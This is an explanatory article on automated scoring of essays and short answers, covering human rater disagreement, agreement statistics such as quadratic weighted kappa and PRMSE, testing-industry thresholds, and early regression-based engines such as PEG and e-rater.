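# Automated scoring of essays and other open-ended student work: how well machines agree with human raters, and where their scores are trusted

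## Open-ended work and how people score it

Automated scoring is the use of a computer program to score work that a student has composed, such as a sentence on why ice floats, a paragraph about a poem or an essay of several pages. Testing specialists call such work an open-ended response or, in American tests, a constructed response, as opposed to a multiple-choice answer. Researchers have worked on scoring essays by computer since the 1960s. For most of that time they fitted each program to essays that people had already scored. More recently they have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testing bodies disagree about how far to trust the results. Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, does not allow a machine to be the only scorer of a student's work, while Texas reports machine scores for most written answers on its state tests. Both judge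 a machine by comparing its scores with those of trained people reading the same work, whose own scoring is inconsistent.

A short answer runs from a word to a few sentences. A rater (a person trained to score student work, whom British exam boards call a marker or examiner) scores it mainly for content, such as whether the student named the right gas or gave a reason for the war. An essay runs to hundreds of words, and much of its score depends on the quality of the writing and the argument. Williamson describes both kinds of scoring in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026. For a typical short answer, raters look for particular points and give credit for each one they find, which can come down to matching words against a list. For an essay, they compare the response with descriptions of several levels of performance, choose the level that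 fits best, and then decide on an exact score within it. The distinction isn't strict, since a long or unexpected short answer also requires a rater to judge its meaning instead of matching words.

The use of a score matters as much as the kind of work. A teacher who reads a draft to decide what to teach next is making a formative assessment, which guides teaching and learning and leaves no lasting result. An essay in a school-leaving exam is a summative assessment, whose result counts towards a certificate, a university place or a school's rating. People call an exam high-stakes when a great deal depends on it. A teacher can correct a mistaken comment on a draft a week later, but a mistaken exam score may be permanent, so exam bodies run checks on summative scoring that no classroom teacher would have time for.

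### Reliability, validity and the construct

Suppose a school wants to measure how well its pupils can argue a case in writing. The ability being measured is called the construct. If a clerk scores the essays by counting words, the scores have near-perfect reliability, the consistency with which the same work gets the same score, because another clerk, or the same clerk a month later, would get the same counts. But the scores have very little validity, which is how far they support the meaning and use that people give them, because a pupil can write a long essay without arguing anything. If an experienced English teacher scores the essays for argument instead, validity goes up but reliability goes down, because another teacher would give slightly different scores.

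Reliability and validity constrain each other. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) sets out the usual formal account, classical test theory, in which an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from variation in T. Under this theory, a test's validity, expressed as a correlation, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 can have a validity of at most 0.8. Raising reliability can also do harm, because a stricter scoring scheme brings raters closer together but may force them to refuse credit to a good answer that the scheme's writers did not foresee.

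Raters are also only one source of error, because students' performance varies from day to day. In a 1951 study described by Meadows and Billington, Finlayson had four raters score children's essays twice, and the team's two sets of scores correlated at 0.94. When the children wrote another essay a week later, a single rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.69 on average. Some of the difference between the two essays' scores would have remained even with perfect scoring.

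### From rubric to appeal

Scoring starts from a rubric, the written criteria for each score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes Estonia's rubric before testing language models on essays from a trial of the country's new digital exam. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. Four concern content and structure (title and introduction, use of sources, argument, conclusion), two concern vocabulary and sentence structure, and three concern spelling, punctuation and layout. The final calculation gives extra weight to content. Some criteria leave a good deal to the rater's taste, such as whether a title is "captivating". Even counting errors takes judgement, because a repeated error of one type counts only once and the rater must decide which errors are of the same type.

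According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), the people who score England's main school exams (GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18) have on average 20 years of teaching experience and 10 of examining experience. Exam boards train them on the rubric, and they must score a sample of real answers to the required standard before they start.

How disagreements between raters are resolved depends on money and time. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two raters score every essay without seeing each other's scores, and the student receives the mean. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third rater reads the essay, a step called adjudication. Universities tend to settle differences by discussion. According to the University of York's undergraduate handbook page *How is my work marked?*, two members of staff score a third-year literature survey independently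 and then agree on a result. They must add a commentary if their scores are at least 10% apart and fall in different degree classes, or if one of them would pass the work and the other fail it.

England's exam boards could hardly have more than one person score every script. Ofqual counted more than 17 million scripts and around 73,000 examiner contracts in the summer of 2025, and the boards have little time before results day. Most scripts therefore get only one examiner, and the boards monitor that examiner's scoring. Senior examiners score a selection of answers in advance, and the boards mix these "seeds" into each examiner's on-screen work, typically about one in twenty. An examiner whose scores differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. Some boards also send a random sample of longer answers to a second examiner, who scores them blind.

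The last safeguard is the appeal. In England, a school can ask the exam board to review a paper, and the board changes the score if it finds an error. The official statistics in *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) show that schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades from summer 2025, and that the boards changed 1.1% of all grades. About one challenge in four led to a change, nearly always to a higher grade. The GCSE grade that schools challenged most was a 3, one below the 4 that gives students access to further study and skilled work.

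In Estonia, at least two raters read every essay. Karjus and colleagues report that in 2023, 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third reading and ten of them a fourth. Of 69 appeals that year, 51% raised the score. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading, and 60% of 96 appeals succeeded. The third-reading rate covers the whole cohort but reflects only wide gaps between raters. If two raters differ by 25%, there is no third reading and the student gets the average. Only about one student in a hundred appeals, presumably those with the best grounds for complaint, so a 60% success rate does not imply that most scores were too low. Still, appeals raised the scores that the full procedure had given to around 35 students in 2023 and nearly 60 in 2024.

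### How far raters disagree

Evidence that raters disagree goes back to 1912, when Starch and Elliott sent copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, whose scores ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. The teachers had no other papers to compare it with, so the result is weak evidence of how much trained raters with a rubric disagree on a modern exam. Studies of paired raters in British universities are closer to present practice. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

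Laming (1990) examined a university's exam answers, which pairs of raters had scored blind. The correlations between raters ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the next, and Laming concluded that the second year's scores were too imprecise to support the degree classes awarded. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units of a psychology degree, with weaker agreement on optional units that few students took. But when Dracup averaged each student's scores over all units, the correlation between first and second raters was 0.93, and the great majority of students could expect an overall result within two per cent of their true score. Averaging reduces the error because a student who is scored harshly in one unit may be scored generously in another.

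Dracup's and Laming's studies still serve as the human benchmark for machines. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite 0.47 to 0.93 from Dracup and 0.47 to 0.72 from Laming, but the Laming range covers only the better of his two years. Including the worse year makes human agreement considerably weaker, so an unimpressive machine looks better by comparison.

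Second raters on university courses often agree with the first much more closely than this, according to *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from SEDA, a British association for staff development in universities. It points out that raters in the research studies worked separately and could not confer. On real courses the second rater may see the first score before giving one, which *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* describes as ordinary double marking. Agreement reached that way is partly due to the first score, so the blind studies are a better guide to how closely two people would agree if they scored separately.

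How closely two scorings agree depends heavily on the subject. Meadows and Billington summarise Murphy's work on 1970s exams in England, which compared original scores with a second scoring. The correlation was 0.98 or higher on every mathematics paper, but 0.73, 0.85 and 0.76 on the three written papers of an English A level. For the English exam as a whole, it was 0.91.

*Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, is the fullest official analysis of recent exams. Ofqual published it in November 2018. They collected 16.4 million cases from the summer of 2017 in which an answer had two scores, almost all of them seeds, and treated the senior examiners' score as "definitive". For each question they calculated the average gap between an ordinary examiner's score and the definitive one, and how widely the gaps varied. They then combined the questions in each qualification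 and worked out how often errors of that size would move a student across a grade boundary. The chance of receiving the definitive grade was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

A probability of 0.52 means that a student of English has little better than an even chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, took its title from an average over all subjects. In 2026 The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that many thousands of those pupils could have passed had senior examiners graded them. Both counts treat the senior examiner's view as correct. Rhead and colleagues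 accept that some answers have more than one defensible score, and that allowing for this would raise their probabilities somewhat. They also compared questions worth six points with studies from other countries and found that English examiners agreed about as often as raters elsewhere. Ofqual told the UK Parliament much the same in 2025, describing marking as generally good. These findings are compatible with the 0.52 figure for English. The low rate of successful challenges doesn't contradict it either, because schools challenge few grades and reviewers look for errors rather than scoring the paper afresh. Sherwood, writing in the magazine SecEd, objects that Ofqual has published the subject-by-subject figures only once.

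### Where the differences come from

Raters disagree partly because some are more severe and give everybody slightly lower scores than a colleague would. In a 1996 study that Meadows and Billington describe, Lunz and colleagues trained judges for three hours before they scored laboratory tissue slides on a four-point scale. Significant differences remained, and the researchers concluded that judges "cannot be trained, cajoled or coerced into judging with exactly the same severity". Correlation does not measure these differences, since a rater who scores every essay ten points lower than another rater still correlates perfectly with that rater. For that reason, researchers have looked for other measures of agreement since the 1960s. If one severe person scores the whole exam, the order of the candidates does not change, but with thousands of examiners, a student's result depends on which one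 scores the script.

Raters' severity may also drift over time, though the evidence conflicts. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters of writing for seven days and found that ten had become significantly harsher or more lenient by the last day. Studies of GCSE and A level examiners around the same time found little or no change over the scoring period, and one study of judges over ten years found them mostly constant. Scores can be less consistent after longer gaps. At California State University, readers scored the same two essays a year apart on a six-point scale, without knowing they had seen them before, and gave an identical score only 20% of the time.

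A third error is the halo effect, in which one impression of a student influences the scores on every criterion. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* reports scores consistent with this. Supervisors, who had watched the students work, gave them an average of 4.12 for performance and 4.64 for the written report. Second raters, who scored only the report, averaged 5.16. The supervisors' average for the report fell between their average for performance and the second raters' average for the report, as it would if their impression of the student had influenced how they scored the report. Supervisors who were more or less generous throughout could produce the same pattern, so the averages alone cannot separate halo from severity.

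An essay's score also depends on the essays the rater has just read. Student teachers in a 1975 experiment gave average essays significantly lower scores after reading five good ones than after reading five poor ones. Later experimenters could not remove the effect by warning raters about it or giving them model essays. Handwriting also affects scores. Briggs had teachers score the same exam scripts copied out in five different hands, and concluded in 1980 that handwriting might decide whether some 16-year-olds passed. This makes the scores less valid as well as less reliable, because they are not meant to measure neatness.

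Other differences are harder to call errors. SEDA describes a university department whose raters gave different scores because they were looking for different things and holding students to different standards. Corsi and colleagues likewise cite research in which experienced assessors in one department interpreted the same criteria differently. One reader may value an original argument that another finds poorly supported, and a rubric that includes both originality and support does not settle which should count for more. Williamson therefore uses "accuracy" only for questions with an objectively correct answer. For essays, where several scores may be legitimate, she prefers to describe a rater's agreement with the principal examiner.

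## How agreement with human raters is measured

Researchers measure a machine's agreement with human raters using several statistics, which can rank the same two scorers in opposite orders. Suppose a human rater scores 100 essays from 1 to 4 and gives 10 ones, 40 twos, 40 threes and 10 fours. A machine gives the same scores, except that it changes every one to a two and every four to a three, so it never gives a one or a four. A second human rater also differs from the first by one point on 20 essays, but gives each score as often as the first, because five ones become twos, five twos become ones, and the same exchange happens between threes and fours. Quadratic weighted kappa is higher for the second rater (0.85, against 0.78 for the machine), but Pearson correlation is higher for the machine (0.87, against 0.85 for the second rater).

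### Counting and averaging the differences

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which two scorers give the same score. The machine and the second human each match the first human on 80% of essays. Adjacent agreement usually means the share of essays on which the two scores are identical or one point apart, and here it is 100% for both. These percentages are easy to understand, but on a short scale they can be high even for a poor scorer. A machine that gave all 100 essays a two would reach 90% adjacent agreement, because only the fours are more than one point away. Researchers allow a wider margin on long scales. Corsi and colleagues, who study three universities that score out of 100, count two scores as adjacent if they are within three points, so their figure is not comparable with one from a four-point scale.

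Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between two scores, regardless of which is higher. Some researchers prefer the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap, because it gives large errors more weight. If two scorers differ by one point on 20 of 100 essays and agree on the rest, the MAE is 0.2 and the RMSE is 0.45. If they instead differ by two points on 10 essays, the MAE is still 0.2 but the RMSE rises to 0.63.

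The standardized mean difference (SMD) shows whether the machine scores higher or lower than the human raters on average, which neither figure does. It is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the human scores, and others pool the two sets. In the example, the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.81. The SMD is 0 for both scorers, because the machine raised the scores of ten essays and lowered those of ten others, which left its average at 2.5.

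By correlation with the first human's scores, the machine (0.87) is a slightly better scorer than the second human (0.85). The machine never ranks an essay above one that the first human scored higher, but the second human sometimes does. Correlation doesn't change when one rater is harsher than another by a constant amount, and it falls only slightly when a machine squeezes the scores towards the middle.

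### Quadratic weighted kappa

Two raters who give most essays a three will often agree even if they read carelessly. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a later version that also takes account of the size of each disagreement, and research on essay scoring has relied on it for over two decades. It penalises a disagreement by its square, so one two-point error costs as much as four one-point errors. The formula is:

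QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that received score i from the human and score j from the machine. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected to receive that pair if the machine's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays. It equals the share of i's among the human scores times the share of j's among the machine scores. The top of the fraction is then the average squared gap between the human and machine scores, and the bottom is the average squared gap expected by chance. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than shuffled scores, and negative values are possible.

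Many papers divide the weight by a constant. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) uses (N − 1)², where N is the number of possible scores, and *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) uses (N + 1)². The choice doesn't affect the result, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

The chance term has a simpler form. Take a human score H and a machine score M that someone has paired at random. The average of H − M is the difference between the two means. Because the pairing is random, the variance of H − M (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The average square of any quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The chance term is therefore the two variances plus the squared difference of the means:

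QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (σ²ₕ + σ²ₘ + (μₕ − μₘ)²)

In the example, the human scores have a variance of 0.65, while the machine's have a variance of 0.25 because it uses only two of the four scores. The means are equal, so the chance term is 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90. The average squared gap is 0.2, since 20 of the 100 essays have a gap of one. The machine's QWK is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. The second human's scores have the same variance as the first's, so the chance term is 1.30 and the QWK is 1 − 0.2/1.3 = 0.85.

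| Compared with the first human | Machine | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standardized mean difference | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Only QWK puts the second human ahead. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows why by writing QWK as the correlation multiplied by a factor, which is 2σₕσₘ divided by the same chance term. This factor is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and less than 1 otherwise. It is 1 for the second human, so QWK equals the correlation, but 0.90 for the machine, so a correlation of 0.87 becomes a QWK of 0.78.

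*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses a common verbal scale that labels a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect". The machine's QWK and the second human's fall on different sides of 0.8, although both made the same number of errors of the same size.

### The industry's thresholds

Most testing programmes decide whether a machine is good enough using thresholds from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a study from the American testing organisation ETS, describes how the industry applies them. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70. The machine's QWK with a human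 should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans, a gap called degradation. The standardised mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores should be within 0.15 of zero. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* applies the same limits to the state's reading and writing tests.

The 0.70 threshold comes from a convention about correlation. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for, so a machine that just meets the threshold accounts for about half (0.49) of the variation in the human scores. This reasoning applies to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) only when the machine's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores.

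The machine in the example passes all three tests. Its QWK is 0.78, which is 0.07 below the second human's, and its SMD is 0. Yet it gave the wrong score to ten students who wrote the weakest essays and ten who wrote the strongest. A machine that gave a 2 to every essay the human scored 1, and matched the human on everything else, would have an SMD of 0.12 and a QWK of 0.91, which is higher than the second human's. If the pass mark were 2, that machine would pass every student who should have failed.

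One threshold can catch errors that another misses. Casabianca and colleagues took a machine that closely matched human scores on one question and raised all its scores by more than half a standard deviation. QWK was still 0.78, so the machine would have failed only the SMD limit. But SMD can be near zero even when individual scores are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

According to Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Williamson and colleagues meant the thresholds for machines that work alongside human raters, where a person's score can expose a bad one from the machine. The thresholds offer much weaker support for using a machine as the sole scorer. Doewes and colleagues add that the human raters must first agree well with each other, because a machine's agreement with unreliable scores is weak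 evidence that it scores well.

### Why QWK moves with the spread of scores

The chance term contains the two variances, so QWK measures a scorer's errors relative to the spread of the scores. The same errors produce a lower QWK when the essays are similar in quality. Suppose the second human again differs from the first by one point on 20 essays and uses each score as often as the first does. If the class has 25 essays at each of the four scores, QWK is 0.92. With the original split of 10, 40, 40 and 10, it is 0.85. With 5, 45, 45 and 5, it is 0.78, the same as for the machine that never gave a one or a four. A company could therefore raise its machine's QWK without improving the machine, by testing it on a sample with more very weak and very strong essays.

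Doewes and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 pairs of scores, nearly all of them pairs of nines. The two raters differ on only four responses, which is 99.6% exact agreement (the paper gives 99.8%), but QWK is 0.49. Researchers call such cases the kappa paradox. QWK is low because a rater who gave everyone a nine without reading anything would agree with either rater just as often. The only evidence that these raters can tell a good response from a poor one comes from the five responses that did not get two nines, and they disagree on four of those. The low QWK fairly summarizes that evidence, but it is a poor guide to how many students got the wrong score.

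Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence against the 0.70 threshold for QWK. They trained a scoring model on essays with scores from 0 to 3, and its predictions matched the human scores 66% of the time, with a QWK of 0.765. They then altered the table of results so that more of the agreements fell on a score of 1, while keeping exact matches at 66%. QWK dropped to 0.599. When they moved this large block of agreements from the middle of the scale to the end, QWK rose to 0.855. A testing programme that followed the threshold would reject the model in the first case and accept it in the second, although it matched the human scores equally often in both.

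Measured agreement also depends on how a programme combines two raters' scores. Doewes and colleagues used the same essays and raters to train models to predict the higher of two human scores, their average, or their sum. The sum gave the highest QWK for all six sets of essays they tried. For one set, QWK was 0.720 with the higher score, 0.714 with the average and 0.784 with the sum. Rounding is a more likely cause than the longer scale, which was their explanation. The average of a two and a three is 2.5, which has to be rounded on a whole-number scale, while their sum is exactly five. Lengthening the scale by doubling every score would not change QWK, because its numerator and denominator would both grow fourfold.

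They suggest linear weights, which penalise a two-point error twice as much as a one-point error instead of four times as much. Linear weighted kappa hardly changed between the three ways of combining scores. Using it would require a new threshold, since 0.70 applies to the quadratic version. Kappa also compares only two raters at a time. With three or more, researchers can average the kappas of every pair or use another statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

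In the newest criticism of QWK, *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) examined how it behaves as the number of essays, the unevenness of their spread across the scores, and the length of the scale change. Using a public set of essays and data they constructed, they found conditions in which QWK was unstable or misleading. They note that researchers have kept using it for two decades despite repeated criticism. QWK can be unstable in small samples partly because a few essays at the ends of the scale contribute much of the variance, so one more or one fewer of them can change it noticeably. Corsi and colleagues had only 153 assignments for choosing their prompts, so they used RMSE instead.

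Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of AC2, a statistic that Kilem Gwet developed. AC2 also corrects for chance, but it estimates chance agreement differently, so its value doesn't drop sharply when most essays get the same score. This solves the problem of the 1,000 nines but not that of the example machine, which again comes out ahead of the second human, with an AC2 of 0.95 against 0.94 using quadratic weights. QWK's dependence on the spread of each set of scores is part of what makes it unstable, but that dependence also lowers QWK when a machine's scores are too close together.

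Normalised QWK handles the spread differently. Corsi and colleagues divide QWK by the highest value it could reach, given how often each scorer used each score. The result measures how well the machine ranks the essays, regardless of whether it uses the scale as the human does. The example machine gets a perfect 1.00, because no other assignment of its twos and threes would have agreed more closely with the first human. The second human gets 0.85. Normalised QWK is useful alongside ordinary QWK, since a large gap between them points to a machine that ranks essays well but uses the wrong scores. Normalised QWK alone would completely hide this fault in the example machine.

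### One rater or the average of two

Researchers often compare a machine's scores with the average of two raters' scores. The average is a better target than a single rater's score because the raters' random errors partly cancel. But using the average also raises the machine's QWK, even if the machine itself has not improved.

Uto uses classical test theory to calculate how rater error affects agreement, taking a response's true score to be the average it would get from a very large number of raters. Let ρ be the reliability of a single rater, which is also the expected correlation between two raters. The average of two raters then has a reliability of 2ρ/(1 + ρ). If the scorers have matching means and spreads, two raters compared with each other get a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of about ρ. Compared with the average of two human raters, a machine exactly as accurate as one rater gets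 √(ρ × 2ρ/(1 + ρ)), and a machine that predicts the true score perfectly gets √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)). When ρ is 0.5, the three values are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.82. Even the perfect machine falls short of 1 because the average of two raters still contains some of their errors.

Uto calculated these values for two public collections of essays. ASAP, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize competition, has eight sets of 723 to 1,805 essays each. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, with separate scores for six qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto then trained a scoring model built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, on each collection.

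| QWK, average over the sets or qualities | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters with each other | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A machine as accurate as one rater, with the average of two | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| A perfect machine, with the average of two | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Uto's BERT model, with the average of two | 0.75 | 0.54 |

On ELLIPSE the BERT model was less accurate than a single human rater. Its agreement with the raters' average was 0.54, while a machine as accurate as one rater would have reached 0.58. Many papers would report the model as above human level because the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.50. On ASAP the model matched the raters' agreement with each other but fell short on the fair comparison, which is with a single rater's accuracy. Stronger models passed that test. One reached 0.82 on ASAP and another 0.69 on ELLIPSE, although their developers had prepared the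 data somewhat differently from Uto.

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters favour long essays, for example, averaging two raters' scores does not remove that bias, and a machine that predicted the true score would agree with them less than the calculation implies.

The same effect weakens the rule that a machine's agreement with a human may be at most 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They also simulated 200 raters, in four groups whose members' scores correlated with each other at 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.80, and compared the same machine scores with the averages of pairs of raters from each group. The machine's correlation with the human average rose from 0.69 for the least consistent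 raters to 0.86 for the most consistent. However, the machine appeared to beat less reliable raters more easily, with a lead over the agreement between the two humans that ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 depending on the pair.

### Estimating agreement with the true score

Loukina and colleagues recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), an existing statistic from educational measurement that tries to remove raters' errors from the comparison. It compares the machine's scores with the true scores instead of the scores raters gave.

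Researchers can't observe true scores, but they can estimate how large the raters' errors are by having two raters score some of the responses independently. If the errors are random, the average squared gap between the machine's score and a single rater's is the machine's mean squared error against the true score plus the rater's own, so subtracting the rater's leaves the machine's. PRMSE is 1 minus the ratio of the machine's mean squared error to the variance of the true scores. A value of 0 means the machine predicts the true scores no better than giving everyone the average would, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

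In the simulation, PRMSE for the same machine stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever raters supplied the scores. Without the correction, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. PRMSE also ranked 25 simulated machines correctly when each faced different raters, which the usual statistics failed to do. The method requires extra human scoring. Loukina and colleagues advise having two people score at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or about 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With too few, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real proportion. They simulated only the random, independent errors that the method assumes, so their results don't show how accurate it is when raters share biases.

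Casabianca and colleagues studied how low PRMSE can go before students' results suffer. On an English proficiency test taken by 11,532 school students, they replaced the human scores on one two-point question with those of a machine whose PRMSE was 0.986, then worked out each student's performance level. On the full test of 32 questions, 99.3% of students kept the level they had under human scoring. When the researchers added random noise to the machine's scores until PRMSE fell to 0.46, 96.8% kept their level. On a 16-question version, where the one question counted for more, only 90.0% did. They suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70. For values from there up to about 0.95, they suggest considering how much of the final result depends on the machine and what that result means for the student. The evidence comes from a single question, and a test on which a machine scores most of the writing would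 need stricter limits.

PRMSE can also contradict the older statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both acceptable to any testing programme, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

PRMSE does not reveal that the machine's scores are too narrowly spread in the 100-essay example. If the machine's errors were independent of the raters', PRMSE would be 0.82 for both the machine and the second human, because their squared errors are the same size. The machine loses more for spreading its scores too little than the human does for spreading them too much, but its scores also correlate better with the true scores, and the two effects cancel. Casabianca and colleagues point out that PRMSE is highest when the machine's scores vary less than the raters' do, whereas QWK is highest when the two spreads match, so a developer who tunes a machine for one gives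 up something on the other. The quickest way to check for missing top and bottom scores is to count how often each scorer gives each score. In the example, the human column has ten ones and ten fours, and the machine column has none. All three language models that Corsi and colleagues tested on real assignments narrowed the range in a similar way.

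## Scoring engines trained on human scores

A trained scoring engine predicts the score that a human rater would give. Its developers start with responses to one question, typically a few hundred, that trained people have already scored. They turn each response into numbers called features, such as its length or its rate of spelling mistakes. They then fit a statistical model, which means finding the formula that best reproduces the human scores from the features. Next they measure how well the formula agrees with the raters on scored responses that were kept out of the fitting, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any set of scores, including the raters' mistakes, and still do badly on new work. If the agreement is good enough, the engine scores responses that nobody has read. Texas uses an engine of this kind for its state tests.

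### A regression with three features

The simplest model is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose raters have scored eight essays from 1 to 6, and developers have measured each essay's length, its errors per 100 words, and the share of its words that are on a list of topic-related terms.

| Words | Errors per 100 words | Topic words | Human score | Predicted score |
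|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 20% | 6 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 10% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 10% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 20% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 10% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 20% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 10% | 2 | 1.5 |

Predicted score = 0.5 + (words ÷ 100) − 0.5 × (errors per 100 words) + 0.1 × (percentage of topic words)

Regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and human scores. Here every prediction is off by half a point, and no other weights would give a smaller sum. The weights are easy to check by hand because the eight essays cover every combination of the features. The four long essays average 4.5 and the four short ones 2.5, a difference of two points for 200 extra words, or one point per hundred. In real essays the features are correlated, since students who write more may also make fewer mistakes, so a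 computer has to work out all the weights together.

A new essay of 350 words, with three errors per 100 words and 12% topic words, gets 0.5 + 3.5 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.7, which rounds to 4. If the student adds 100 more words of the same kind, the prediction rises to 4.7 and rounds to 5, even if the extra words only repeat the argument. The raters may have preferred the long essays because their writers had more to say, but the formula adds points for the length itself. Critics have exploited this weakness with nonsense essays.

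The predictions also vary less than the human scores, with a standard deviation of 1.22 against 1.32. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, point out that regression generally has this effect and that a testing programme might find it unacceptable. They stretch the scores from e-rater, which ETS has used since 1999, until the mean and spread match those of a single human rater, even though narrower scores generally agree better with human ones.

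### Turning an essay into numbers

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described the method in 1967. PEG counted surface properties of the text and used multiple regression to weight the counts to predict human ratings. Page called a quality that raters care about, such as fluency, a "trin" (for intrinsic), and a countable stand-in for it a "prox" (for approximation). Essay length, sentence length and punctuation could serve as proxes.

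Thirty such variables together reached a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, according to *Robo-Grader*, Open Oregon's account of PEG's history. *Making the Grade*, Viadero's 1995 profile of Page, reported that two human judges correlate at only about 0.50 to 0.60. The comparison favors PEG, because a multiple correlation measures the fit to the same essays that supplied the weights, and the fit to new essays is usually worse. Still, Page had shown that a 1960s computer could predict essay scores without analyzing meaning. Anyone could also read PEG's formula and see which counts raised a score.

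By the 1990s, engines had many more features and were harder to explain. The first version of e-rater had more than 60, and a statistical procedure selected the most useful ones for each question. Attali and Burstein object that a feature could count toward the score on one question but not another, or raise scores on one and lower them on another. Their second version of e-rater has a fixed set of ten features, whose weights can come from regression or from experts' judgement.

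Four of the ten features are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammatical errors, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words, or of parts of speech, that are much rarer in a large body of edited text than chance would predict. Two more features describe the essay's structure, based on a program that labels passages as thesis, main point, support or conclusion. One compares these passages with a five-paragraph plan that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A fourth main point earns no extra credit. The other, development, is the average length of the passages. Two further features measure vocabulary level and average word length.

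The last two features compare an essay's words with those of essays that people have already scored. The program turns each essay into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per word, and gives more weight to words that few essays contain. It calculates the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the essays use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. One feature is the score level whose essays have the most similar vocabulary, and the other is the similarity to the highest-scoring essays. On average these two features made up only 15% of the total weight, while organization and development counted most.

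Attali and Burstein fitted the weights of the scoring engine e-rater to one rater's scores, then compared its scores with a second rater's, using more than 25,000 essays on 64 questions. On every programme except the argument essays of the GMAT, a business school admission test, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did. They don't consider this agreement sufficient, because a machine that measured only essay length would agree with raters almost as well as another rater does.

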